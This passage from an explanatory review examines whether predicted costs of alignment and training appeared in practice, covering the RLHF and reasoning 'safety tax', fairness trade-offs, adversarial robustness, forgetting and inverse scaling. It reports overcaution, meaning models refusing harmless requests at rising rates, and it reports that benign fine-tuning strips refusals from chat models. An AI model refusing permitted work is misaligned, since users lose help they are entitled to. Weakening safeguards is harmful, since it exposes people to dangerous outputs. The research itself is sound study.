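A consistent loss of performance did appear in a smaller model. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) worked mainly with OpenLLaMA-3B, which has three billion weights. They had the model write several answers to each prompt, fine-tuned it on the answers that a reward model scored highest, and repeated the process. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell.

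These results are compatible with Anthropic's. A model with three billion weights is in the size range where Bai's team also saw losses. The baselines also differed. Bai's team compared RLHF models with raw ones, while Lin's team compared them with a model already trained to follow instructions. If the gain at Anthropic came from learning to follow instructions, Lin's baseline already included much of it, so the comparison would mostly show the losses.

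The best remedy that Lin's team found was to average the weights of the model before and after RLHF:

θ_avg = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

Here θ₀ is the model before RLHF, θ₁ is the model after it, and α is between 0 and 1. The team recommended α = 0.2. At that value, a weight that was 0.50 before RLHF and 0.60 after it becomes 0.52 in the averaged model. Averaging requires no further training, so a developer can try many values of α with little compute.

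Averaging is possible here because the second model started from the first, so the two remain similar. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would normally produce a network that doesn't work. Lin and colleagues suggest that the mixture works well because the models rely on partly different features of the text, and a combination of features is less likely to fail all at once. They expected averaging to help most in the early layers, which represent basic properties of words that every task needs. When they averaged only the first eight of 26 layers, both the reward and the test scores improved. They then developed a version with a separate α for each third of the network.

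On Zephyr-7B-β, a public model with seven billion weights, this version raised the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. GPT-4 also preferred its answers to a reference model's 9.3% of the time, up from 8.1%. These gains are small, and the team acknowledged that its method did not fully eliminate the tax. In the main experiments, every remedy lost some reward when applied strongly enough, and plain averaging gave a better compromise than nearly all the others.

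Lin's team also tried replaying pre-training data, a remedy close to OpenAI's. Replay did worse than averaging on two of three tests, even with up to four times as much replayed data as RLHF data. Even the largest amount was only about 0.01% of the pre-training data. Companies often keep their pre-training data private, which makes replay harder for outside developers.

### The safety tax in reasoning models

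The concern returned in 2025 with reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Training a model to reason this way can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, so developers may add safety training afterward. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined this in s1.1-32B, a public reasoning model with 32 billion weights. Reasoning training had raised the model's average score on three math and science tests from 40.8% to 63.4%, but it had also raised the share of harmful answers to a set of dangerous or offensive questions from 16.7% to 60.4%.

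Huang's team then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 safety examples for five passes. In one version, each example had short, fixed reasoning followed by a refusal. This cut harmful answers to 0.8% of the questions, but the average reasoning score fell to 32.5%, below its level before the model had any reasoning training. The other version used SafeChain, a dataset with long reasoning about each request. The average reasoning score then fell only to 56.3%, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the questions.

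The team repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models built from the same original model. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of correct answers on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, followed by the percentage of harmful answers.

| Model | Before safety training | After short refusals | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6 / 60.4 | 35.4 / 0.8 | 51.5 / 30.8 |
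| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6 / 50.7 | 40.4 / 6.3 | 54.6 / 42.1 |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 1.2 | 41.4 / 30.5 |

With SafeChain, the DeepSeek model lost only one point and became only slightly safer. That loss amounts to two questions on a 198-question test, which is well within chance. LIMO lost eight points without becoming any safer, so its loss was not simply a result of safer behavior. The safety test is also broad. One question that the team counted as harmful asked for "the f word in Spanish".

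Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. They also suspected that the smaller DeepSeek model lost the least accuracy because the style of the SafeChain examples, which came from a larger DeepSeek model, was familiar to it.

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested that idea on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the first model. They asked the model to rewrite each safety example in its own words, discarded rewrites that rambled or commented on the instructions, and trained it on the rest. The rewrites kept roughly the same content as the original examples. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests.

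| Safety dataset | After original examples | After rewritten examples | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal (short refusals) | 18.5% | 48.7% | 77% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 58% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 20% |

With the first two datasets, most of the accuracy loss came from the wording of the examples, not from teaching the model to refuse. Rewriting the examples reduced safety only slightly. The average safety score after training on the short refusals was 96.3% instead of 99.5%, compared with 38.3% before any safety training. However, every rewritten dataset still left the model's accuracy at least nine points below where it started. Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse harmful requests effectively, so five rounds of training on 1,000 examples may be far more than necessary.

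A different remedy acts on the training steps themselves. The first-order calculation in the opening section showed that a step taken for one purpose harms another when the two gradients point in conflicting directions. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, compute one gradient for safety, g_s, and one for reasoning, g_r, and check their inner product. If it is negative, they replace the safety gradient with

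g_s − (g_s · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

This removes the part of the safety step that works against reasoning and keeps the rest. If the reasoning gradient g_r is (1, 0) and the safety gradient g_s is (−0.6, 0.8), their inner product is −0.6 and the corrected safety gradient is (0, 0.8). The guarantee that the correction won't harm reasoning holds only to a first approximation, and only for the kinds of reasoning in the training data. The team also trained the model on mathematics, code and general questions at the same time as safety.

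Sun's team claims to have effectively eliminated the safety tax, and the averages nearly support this. The average score on five tests went from 45.9% to 47.4% for a model with 1.5 billion weights, from 65.5% to 64.8% for one with 7 billion, and from 73.4% to 73.8% for one with 14 billion. But the 7-billion model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, and small gains on other tests hid most of that drop in the average. The gradient correction only partly explains the good averages. Without it, the same model scored 1.2 points lower on LiveCodeBench and 2.5 points lower on a mathematics test.

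The 7-billion-parameter model lost only about four points on average when the team used standard reinforcement learning with a single safety reward, or fine-tuned it on STAR-1. In the experiments by Xie's team, another model of about the same size had lost 17 points after fine-tuning on STAR-1. The two teams used different tests, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the safety tax clearly depends a great deal on the model and the training details. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that remedies reduce the tax but leave a slight loss.

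### Refusing harmless questions

Accuracy tests do not measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, though this matters to users. The method of Sun and colleagues left the model's mathematics score unchanged but raised the share of harmless requests it refused from 4.7% to 22.3%. Without the harmless examples that the team added to prevent such refusals, the share was 47.7%. The safety score rose from 52% to 96% in the same comparison, so a developer might accept the additional refusals.

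*How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) calls this second side effect a "safety tax". The researchers asked 26 models survey questions about values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. They calculated the tax by subtracting the refusal rate on harmless subjects from the rate on sensitive ones, such as domestic violence or the acceptance of gay people. Models that had been through the full sequence of training refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the harmless ones, a tax of 11.5 percentage points.

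The training recipe predicted this tax better than model size did. Among the 17 models whose size was public, size and tax had a correlation of 0.17, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). With so few models, a standard approximation puts the true correlation between about −0.3 and 0.6, so a moderate effect of size remains possible. The evidence for the recipe is stronger because it compares versions of the same model. OLMo-32B refused 9.3% of the sensitive questions after its first stage of fine-tuning, 18.6% after training on people's preferences, and 35.7% after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

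OLMo's accuracy on the sensitive questions it did answer hardly changed between the last two training stages, although its refusals nearly doubled. Zahraei and colleagues also found that when models refused, the probabilities they assigned to the possible answers were, on average, closer to the human survey results than the answers they gave freely. The models still had the knowledge but refused to answer, which is easier to correct than a lost ability. GPT-5 had a tax near zero and the highest accuracy on the sensitive questions, so safety training does not necessarily cause these refusals.

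Alignment therefore reduced ability in small models and after crude safety training, which could erase everything that reasoning training had gained. In larger assistants the loss on general tests was small or absent, though companies had by then adopted precautions that may have prevented some of it. The prediction that aligned models must be less able than raw ones was wrong as a general rule. Where ability is lost, the mechanism is a form of forgetting that ordinary fine-tuning can also cause. The most persistent side effect of alignment is the refusal of harmless requests.

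### Fairness in public services

Theory also predicts a tradeoff for fairness. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues studied programs that estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. If the only aim is to prevent the most crime for a given number of detentions, the best rule is to detain everyone whose estimated risk is above a single threshold. Common definitions of fairness require equal detention rates or equal error rates across racial groups, for example, which generally means setting a different threshold for each group. The court must then release some defendants who are riskier than others it detains. The team found this conflict between preventing crime and meeting fairness definitions in real data from Broward County, Florida.

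In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) looked for the same loss of accuracy in models used to distribute help. They used data from four projects, which predicted which people who had been in jail would need mental health services, which homes had dangerous violations, which students would drop out of school, and which classroom projects would fail to attract donations. Each program could help only a limited number of cases, so it took the ones its model ranked highest.

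The researchers measured accuracy as precision, the share of cases on the list that turned out to need help. They measured fairness by comparing groups on recall, the share of those in need who made it onto the list. To correct a disparity, they chose a separate cutoff for each group without changing the trained model, so that recall was equal on earlier data and the list stayed the same length. They then checked the lists against later outcomes. Fairness improved substantially, and the loss of accuracy was negligible in all four settings. The result held across different list lengths, times and relative group sizes.

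An invented example shows how this can happen even though the theory is correct. A county can help 500 people, and 300 of the 500 on its list need help, so precision is 60%. In group A, 400 people need help and 220 of them are on the list, so recall is 55%. In group B, 200 people need help and 80 of them are on the list, so recall is 40%.

1. The county removes the 40 people from group A who are closest to the cutoff. Their average risk is 0.52, so about 20.8 of them would have needed help.
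2. It adds the 40 people from group B who are just below the cutoff. Their average risk is 0.48, so about 19.2 of them need help.
3. Recall becomes 49.8% in group A and 49.6% in group B, and the gap of 15 points has almost disappeared.
4. The list now contains 298.4 people in need instead of 300, and precision falls from 60% to 59.7%.

The loss is small because the county exchanges people near the cutoff, who have nearly the same risk whichever side they are on. Moving the cutoffs further increases the loss, which grows faster than the number of people exchanged because the two sets of people differ more in risk. If those removed had an average risk of 0.60 and those added had 0.40, exchanging the same number of people would lower precision to 58.4%.

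The loss of accuracy therefore depends on how many cases lie near the cutoff and on how fairness is defined. Suppose that 60% of one group and 10% of another need help, and the program must select half of each group. At least four-fifths of those selected from the second group would then not need help, however good the model was. A rule requiring equal recall would not force these errors, because it allows selection rates to differ with need.

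The claim that fairness must noticeably reduce accuracy was wrong for programs like the four that Rodolfa's team studied. The team describes the claim as a common assumption, and it is hard to trace to one dated warning. Elsewhere, fairness reduces accuracy under some conditions. A court that demands equal detention rates for groups with very different measured risks, for example, can expect a real loss of accuracy. But if the records are biased, a loss of measured accuracy may not be a loss of true accuracy. Data on arrests, for example, partly reflect where the police patrol.

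### Robustness to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model fail. In a typical test, an attacker is allowed to change each color value of a photograph by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. People hardly notice the difference, but an ordinary classifier that is right 95% of the time on unaltered pictures can be wrong on nearly every altered one.

The standard defense is adversarial training. For each training image, an algorithm first searches for the small alteration δ that causes the largest error, and the model then trains on the altered image. The objective is to minimize

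E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where L is the error on image x with correct label y, and the maximum covers all alterations of size up to ε. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, applied this to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy under a strong attack rose from almost nothing to about 46%, but accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from about 95% to 87%.

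Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the data can make such a loss unavoidable, whatever the training method. Their paper, *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proves this for a simple artificial problem in which each case has a label y of +1 or −1.

1. One strong feature equals y in 95% of cases and −y in the other 5%. It is either +1 or −1, so a small alteration can't reverse it.
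2. There are also many weak features, say 10,000. Each is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1, so any one of them is almost useless.
3. The average of all the weak features has mean 0.03y and a standard deviation of only 0.01. Its sign therefore matches y about 99.9% of the time, better than the strong feature does.
4. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 changes the mean of the weak features from 0.03y to −0.03y. The weak features now look exactly as they would if the label were the opposite.

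A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack, while one that averages the weak features is 99.9% accurate without an attack and about 0.1% accurate with one.

No way of combining the features avoids this problem. Suppose a classifier is right 99% of the time on unaltered cases, and the strong feature is misleading in 5% of them. Even if all the classifier's errors fall within that 5%, its answer must match the weak features in at least four-fifths of those cases. An attacker can create the same disagreement in the other 95% by reversing the weak features, and the classifier will then be wrong in at least four-fifths of those cases too. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most 19%. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p and the classifier's ordinary error rate is d, its accuracy under attack cannot exceed d·p/(1 − p).

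The proof shows that a trade-off can be inherent, but not that photographs resemble the artificial problem it uses. In that problem, a permitted alteration makes one class look like the other. To check whether photographs are similar, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between images of different classes in several standard datasets, using the largest difference in any color value. They reported the results in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair was about 0.21 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas the usual attack can change a value by only 0.031.

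If different classes are always more than 2ε apart, a classifier can be both accurate and robust by assigning each image to the class that contains the nearest possible image. An alteration of up to ε leaves the image within ε of its own class and more than ε from every other, so its classification stays the same. Yang's team concluded that the training methods caused the trade-off and that it is not inherent in these datasets. Some methods let the model's output change too abruptly between neighboring images, and others worked well on the training images but not on new ones. Adding dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, reduced the gap.

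The proof that a robust classifier exists assumes perfect knowledge of which images belong to each class, but a real model learns from a finite sample. Finding that classifier may take far more data or computing power than anyone has. The measured distances also come from samples, and a larger collection might contain closer pairs. The two papers are compatible because they prove different things about different data, but neither shows what practical training can achieve.

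Robust models have improved a great deal but are still less accurate than ordinary classifiers on unaltered photographs. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained large networks on CIFAR-10, adding many generated images to the real ones. Their best model reached about 94% accuracy on unaltered photographs and 74% under attack. Ordinary classifiers were by then close to 100% on unaltered photographs, so robust training still lowered accuracy by roughly six points, compared with about eight in 2018. From the trend in their results, the team predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90% however much computing power developers used.

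In a small trial by the team, people's accuracy on the attacked images leveled off at about the same point. Some of the attacks had changed an image so much that its original label no longer fit. Part of the remaining gap under attack therefore comes from the test, since no classifier should be expected to give a label that people would reject. Ill-fitting labels do not explain the six points lost on unaltered photographs. The loss from robustness training is the only one of the three predicted accuracy losses that has occurred in practice under every leading method, though nobody has shown that it is unavoidable for natural images.

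## Did fine-tuning erase what models knew and how safely they behaved?

Besides safety training, companies also fine-tune models on their own documents, computer code or customer conversations, and may check only whether the model got better at the new task. Researchers have warned that fine-tuning can destroy a model's older skills and knowledge, make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, and cause it to invent facts. All of these effects have appeared in experiments, but careful training removes some of them much more completely than others.

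### How new training overwrites old skills

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described "catastrophic interference", now usually called catastrophic forgetting, in neural networks that learn one task after another. It happens because all tasks share the same weights.

Even a model with only two weights can forget an old task when it is trained on a new one. Suppose both weights equal 1, and the model multiplies each by an input and adds the results. In the old task the inputs are 1 and 1 and the right answer is 2, which the model gives. In the new task the inputs are 1 and 0 and the right answer is 3. Only the first weight affects the new answer, so training raises it from 1 to 3 and leaves the second unchanged. The model now answers 4 on the old task. Weights of 3 and −1 would solve both tasks, but training on the new example alone can't change the second weight. Including the old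 example would change it, which is why replaying old data helps.

By 2023 the evidence on large language models was mixed. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) cites three reports from that year that models fine-tuned on code lost some of their language understanding and common sense. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) cites two other 2023 reports that found language models quite resistant to forgetting. A fall in test scores was also hard to interpret, because a model can fail a test on something it still knows.

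### Lost knowledge and hidden knowledge

To separate the two, Zheng's team trained a language model from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people, with details such as birthdays, universities and employers. The team fine-tuned the model to answer questions about these people, then fine-tuned it again on data about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of the second fine-tuning, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

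The researchers then took copies of the model from different points in this training, retrained each for one pass on half of the original questions, and tested it on the other half. The retraining data did not contain the answers to the test questions, so a model that had really lost those facts would have scored close to zero. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and those from the end of training on the new people still scored 96%. Most of the knowledge was therefore still in the weights, but the model had stopped using it to answer the questions, which Zheng's team calls "spurious forgetting". The repair required a lot of old data, which a developer who downloads someone else's model may not have.

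A less artificial test gave a more mixed result. The team trained Meta's Llama 3 8B on eight tasks in sequence. Its score on finance questions fell from 71% after it learned them to 0% after it learned science questions, then rose to 62% after the next task, arithmetic. Each finance question has only a few possible answers, so even guessing should get some right, and a score of zero suggests that the model was answering in the wrong format. But the science score fell from 59% to about 25% after the arithmetic task and was still 24% at the end. Nobody tried to recover it by retraining, so it is unclear whether the knowledge was lost or only hidden.

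On the biographies, the precautions the team tried varied greatly in their effect. Without any precautions, the final accuracy on the original people was 11%. Freezing the lower layers of the network, so that training could not change them, raised it to 44%. Replaying 20% of the old data raised it to 77%, and replaying 50% raised it to 81%.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, offer an explanation of how facts can become hidden and then return. In their simplified network, each question has a key, a list of numbers that the network uses to look up the answer:

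k = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e

Here μ is the part that all the questions share because they have the same form, and e is the part specific to one person. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys have in common. Suppose the network learns new facts whose answers are all cities that were not among the old answers.

1. At first the network makes similar errors on all the new facts, since it gives too little probability to the new cities. The corrections therefore push in the same direction.
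2. The old questions also contain μ, so this push moves their internal representations too, at a speed proportional to α.
3. The correction specific to any one new fact is much weaker. With 1,000 new facts, each has a weight of 1/1,000. If α is 0.2, the common push has 200 times that weight.
4. The network soon favors the new cities whatever the question, and accuracy on the old facts collapses. The old facts have hardly moved relative to one another, however, so the information that distinguishes them survives.
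5. The network rescales every representation to a fixed size, so a large common shift crowds out the specific parts. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, the shift gets in their way as well, and training reverses it. The old facts come back.
6. Small changes specific to each old fact keep adding up, and these cause a slow and lasting loss.

The same collapse, recovery and slow decline appeared in OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights, when Palit's team taught it facts about invented people, using training data that contained none of the old facts. When the team instead taught it the manufacturers of real products, the old facts did not return during training. A product's type helps predict its manufacturer, so the common shift remained useful and training did not undo it. The model still stored most of the old facts, because they came back when the researchers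 removed a single direction from the change in each weight matrix.

A fact that a model can't retrieve is effectively lost to its users, so the 1989 warning was right about performance, at least when developers train on narrow new data and take no precautions. It was less accurate about the underlying knowledge, much of which survives and can be recovered.

### Training fewer weights

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a popular way to fine-tune a model with less memory. It freezes each original weight matrix W and learns only a correction to it:

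W_new = W + γAB

The matrices A and B are long and thin, and γ is a fixed scaling factor. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, A is 4,096 by 16 and B is 16 by 4,096, so training adjusts only 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. A higher rank allows more complicated corrections.

Biderman's team compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, by training Llama 2 7B on programming or mathematics. They measured forgetting by the model's average score on three tests of common sense and school science. Guessing would score about 33% on these tests, and the models with the least training scored about 65%.

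A method that changes a model less usually teaches it less, so the fairest comparison is between models that learned the new skill about equally well. The table pairs such models from the team's results, with LoRA at rank 256. Each cell gives the score on the new skill, then the score on the general tests.

| Training data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Programming exercises with answers | 49.8% / 63.1% | 49.7% / 44.6% |
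| Ordinary Python code | 22.4% / 61.7% | 21.8% / 59.9% |
| Math problems with answers | 62.5% / 59.9% | 64.1% / 59.9% |
| Web pages about mathematics | 20.3% / 62.0% | 22.4% / 62.9% |

LoRA had a large advantage only for the programming exercises, where full fine-tuning destroyed most of the model's ability above the level of guessing. Full fine-tuning took eight passes through the exercises to reach that result, compared with four for LoRA. After four passes, the fully fine-tuned model scored 47.0% on programming and 51.2% on the general tests, so the extra passes explain only part of the gap. For mathematics, the two methods caused about the same amount of forgetting.

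A model fine-tuned using LoRA with a rank of 16 lost almost none of its old skills after four passes over the training data, but it scored only 35.8% on programming. Developers who choose a low rank to protect old skills may therefore get a model that is worse at programming.

The choice of data made as much difference as the method. Biderman's team also trained Llama 2 on a popular mixture of conversations, code, mathematics and science. With full fine-tuning, the general score was 66.0% after two passes through the data, about as high as in any of the experiments, and 62.1% after six. Forgetting was negligible when the team used varied data and stopped early.

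Later work confirms LoRA's advantage but shows that it is unreliable. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less even when both methods fitted the new task equally well. With large learning rates (the step size η in the opening section's formula), however, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), models trained with ordinary LoRA still lost a substantial amount of their original skill. They retained roughly four percentage points more when training also penalized changes that were likely to damage that skill.

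### Learning from the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning can avoid much of this forgetting without limiting which weights may change. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared it with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate answers from another source. In their version of reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own answers and received a reward for each correct one.

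Researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small language model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. They ran reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning with dozens of settings each and compared the best trade-offs between accuracy on the new task and scores on the benchmarks. With reinforcement learning, benchmark scores barely changed as accuracy on the new task rose. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only with substantial forgetting, and in mathematics even small gains came with a sharp drop in benchmark scores.

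Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method moves the model's answers on the new task from the ones it would originally have given. They measure this distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) · log(π₀(y) / π(y))

Here π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after fine-tuning, and the sum covers all possible answers. In an invented example, a question has two acceptable answers, A and B. The original model gives A 60% of the time, B 30%, and a wrong answer 10%.

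| | A | B | Wrong answer | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 |
| After a reward for any right answer | 66% | 33% | 1% | 0.14 |
| After imitating examples that always give B | 1% | 98% | 1% | 2.33 |

Both trained models are right 99% of the time, but the second has moved about 16 times as far from the original. Reinforcement learning tends to change a model less because the model trains on answers it was already reasonably likely to give, whereas imitation can pull it toward any answer in the training data.

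The KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting between training runs in a small experiment with images, and 71% in the language model experiments. The size of the change in the weights explained much less, between 34% and 58% in the image experiment.

The image experiment also showed that limiting forgetting does not require reinforcement learning. The researchers calculated the set of correct labels closest to the original model's answers, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training on the output of a model already trained with reinforcement learning did as well as reinforcement learning itself. These results fit the finding in the previous section that safety examples damaged reasoning much less when the model had first rewritten them in its own words.

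The language results come from one model with three billion weights, and Shenfeld's team notes that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for the largest systems. Reinforcement learning also requires scoring answers, which is easy for arithmetic but difficult for, say, legal advice.

### Weaker refusals after harmless fine-tuning

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) warned that when a company fine-tunes a chatbot, for example for schools, the chatbot may stop refusing dangerous requests, even if the training data are harmless and the company means well.

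They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat for one pass over standard datasets. Alpaca and Dolly contain ordinary instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains conversations about images. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. GPT-4 rated every response on a scale from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share that received a 5, the most harmful rating.

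| Model and dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2, LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the number of GPT-3.5 Turbo responses rated most harmful from 18 to 105. Both models still avoided the worst rating for most of the instructions, so the fine-tuning weakened their safeguards without removing them. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently more likely to succeed than others.

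Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten their safety training, or that learning to be as helpful as possible may have conflicted with it. The experiment does not distinguish between these possible causes, but it rules out a change of prompt, because the team used the same system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) before fine-tuning, during it and in the tests.

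Training settings affected how much safety the model lost. The figures for Llama 2 come from the officially recommended settings, a learning rate of 0.00002 and batches of 128 examples, with the model's weights updated after each batch. When the team raised the learning rate to 0.00005 and used batches of 16 to 64 examples, the model generally became more harmful. Batches of 16 produce eight times as many updates per pass through the data as batches of 128, and each update is noisier. Further passes did not necessarily make the model more harmful.

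Poor settings can't be the whole explanation, though, since Llama 2 lost much of its safety under the recommended ones. *DataRx* (2026) found that Mistral, which had the weakest safety training of the models in that study, also became substantially less safe at the same low learning rate of 0.00002. The study suggests that earlier work may have underestimated the risk by testing well-protected models at cautious learning rates. It also found that higher learning rates usually gave better accuracy on the new task, so a developer who judges a model only by that accuracy is likely to choose the more dangerous setting.

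Mixing examples of refusals into the training data helped, but even the best mixture Qi's team tested undid less than half of the damage. Adding 250 such examples to Alpaca lowered the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses with the worst rating from 31.8% to 21.8%. The share was 19.7% with 500 examples and 22.1% with 1,000.

These models date from 2023, and the figures do not show how much safety a current commercial model would lose. But *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) still treats the effect as established and cites studies in which as few as 100 harmless examples severely damaged a model's safety. It adds that filters for toxic content cannot catch these examples because they contain nothing toxic. On this evidence, the warning came true, and the known precautions reduce the loss but do not reliably prevent it. Emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior described in the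 opening section, also appeared after narrow fine-tuning, although few researchers had predicted it.

### New facts and invented answers

Language models sometimes state falsehoods as facts, which researchers call hallucination. Many suspected that fine-tuning could encourage this. If the training examples contain facts a model did not learn in pre-training, the model gets a better training score for stating things it has no basis for believing, and it may start to do the same on other questions.

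In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model to answer questions from memory. They varied the share of training examples that introduced new facts and measured how well the model could still use what it already knew. The model learned the unfamiliar examples much more slowly than the familiar ones, but its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly with the number of unfamiliar examples it learned.

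Because models learn unfamiliar examples slowly, a developer can stop training once the model has learned the familiar ones. The model will then have absorbed few of the unfamiliar examples and should hallucinate less. This works well when the purpose is to teach a format or a style. It doesn't help a developer who wants the model to learn the new facts, because the model hallucinates more as it learns them.

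*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes later studies of what models learn from such examples. One found that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers given to unfamiliar questions in training, so a model trained on confident answers to such questions tends to answer new ones confidently too. Another found that the names in newly learned answers become much more probable, even in unrelated contexts.

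The second finding resembles the common shift that Palit and colleagues describe, in which the model starts giving new answers to old questions. In their experiment with invented people, the shift faded once the model had learned the new facts, whereas Gekhman's team found that hallucination increased as the model learned. The experiment with real products fits Gekhman's result better, since recall of the old facts kept declining even after the model had learned every new one. Nobody has yet shown that the same mechanism causes both effects, but if it does, some of these hallucinations occur because the model can't retrieve knowledge it still has.

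Choosing familiar examples avoids much of the problem. *Gradual Learning* (2024) reports that fine-tuning a model on facts it could probably already answer gave better test accuracy than training on everything, and preserved more of its earlier knowledge. However, companies often fine-tune a model because it lacks information, such as the details of their own products. The warning still holds for them, and the risk grows with the number of new facts the model has to memorize.

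## Did larger language models get worse at the tasks where this was predicted?

As developers pre-train language models with more weights, data and computing power, the models' error in predicting text falls steadily and their scores on most tests rise. Some researchers predicted that scores on certain tasks would fall instead, an effect called inverse scaling.

The argument that larger models would get worse at some tasks starts from the difference between predicting text and doing what a user wants. The web is full of misconceptions, bad reasoning and stock phrases, and a model lowers its prediction error by reproducing them. Larger models reproduce them better, so they should be wrong more often where the most common answer is wrong. In an early example, larger models gave fewer correct answers than smaller ones on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because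 of a false belief.

In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) suspected that predicting text actively trains models to behave badly on many tasks, but concluded only that greater size alone may not bring progress on some tasks. A single example would confirm that conclusion, so showing that larger models improve on other tasks can't refute it. To be testable, the prediction must specify a task on which accuracy will keep falling as models grow.

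### The Inverse Scaling Prize

McKenzie's team looked for tasks at which larger language models do worse by running a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize. Entrants submitted at least 300 test examples, an explanation of why the task mattered, and plots of how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed on it. The team offered up to ten third prizes of $5,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and a grand prize of $100,000.

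The organizers then ran the submissions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, to exclude tasks that merely exploited a quirk of GPT-3. For the winning tasks, they also paid workers to answer a sample of the questions, and the workers agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time. This check was necessary because a quiz with "true" and "false" swapped in the answer key would almost certainly show inverse scaling.

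The contest received 50 submissions in the first round and 49 in the second, and entrants could revise a first-round submission and enter it again. The team awarded four third prizes in the first round and seven in the second, but no second or grand prizes, largely because many of the tasks gave too little evidence that failure would matter in real use. Eleven winners out of 99 submissions is weak evidence of how common inverse scaling is, because entrants were looking for tasks that showed it.

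McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes:

| Proposed cause | Winning tasks |
|---|---|
| The model follows memorized text instead of the instructions | Resisting Correction, Memo Trap, Redefine, Prompt Injection |
| The model imitates errors in its training data | Modus Tollens |
| The model does an easier task that resembles the real one | Pattern Match Suppression, NeQA, Sig Figs, Into the Unknown |
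| Correct examples in the prompt suggest a wrong rule | Hindsight Neglect, Repetitive Algebra |

### Judging a bet by its outcome

Hindsight Neglect asks whether someone was right to take a bet.

1. The prompt first gives ten solved examples. In each, a person who took a good bet won money, or a person who took a bad bet lost money.
2. Two rules fit all ten examples. The intended rule is to judge a bet by its expected value, and the other is to judge it by what happened.
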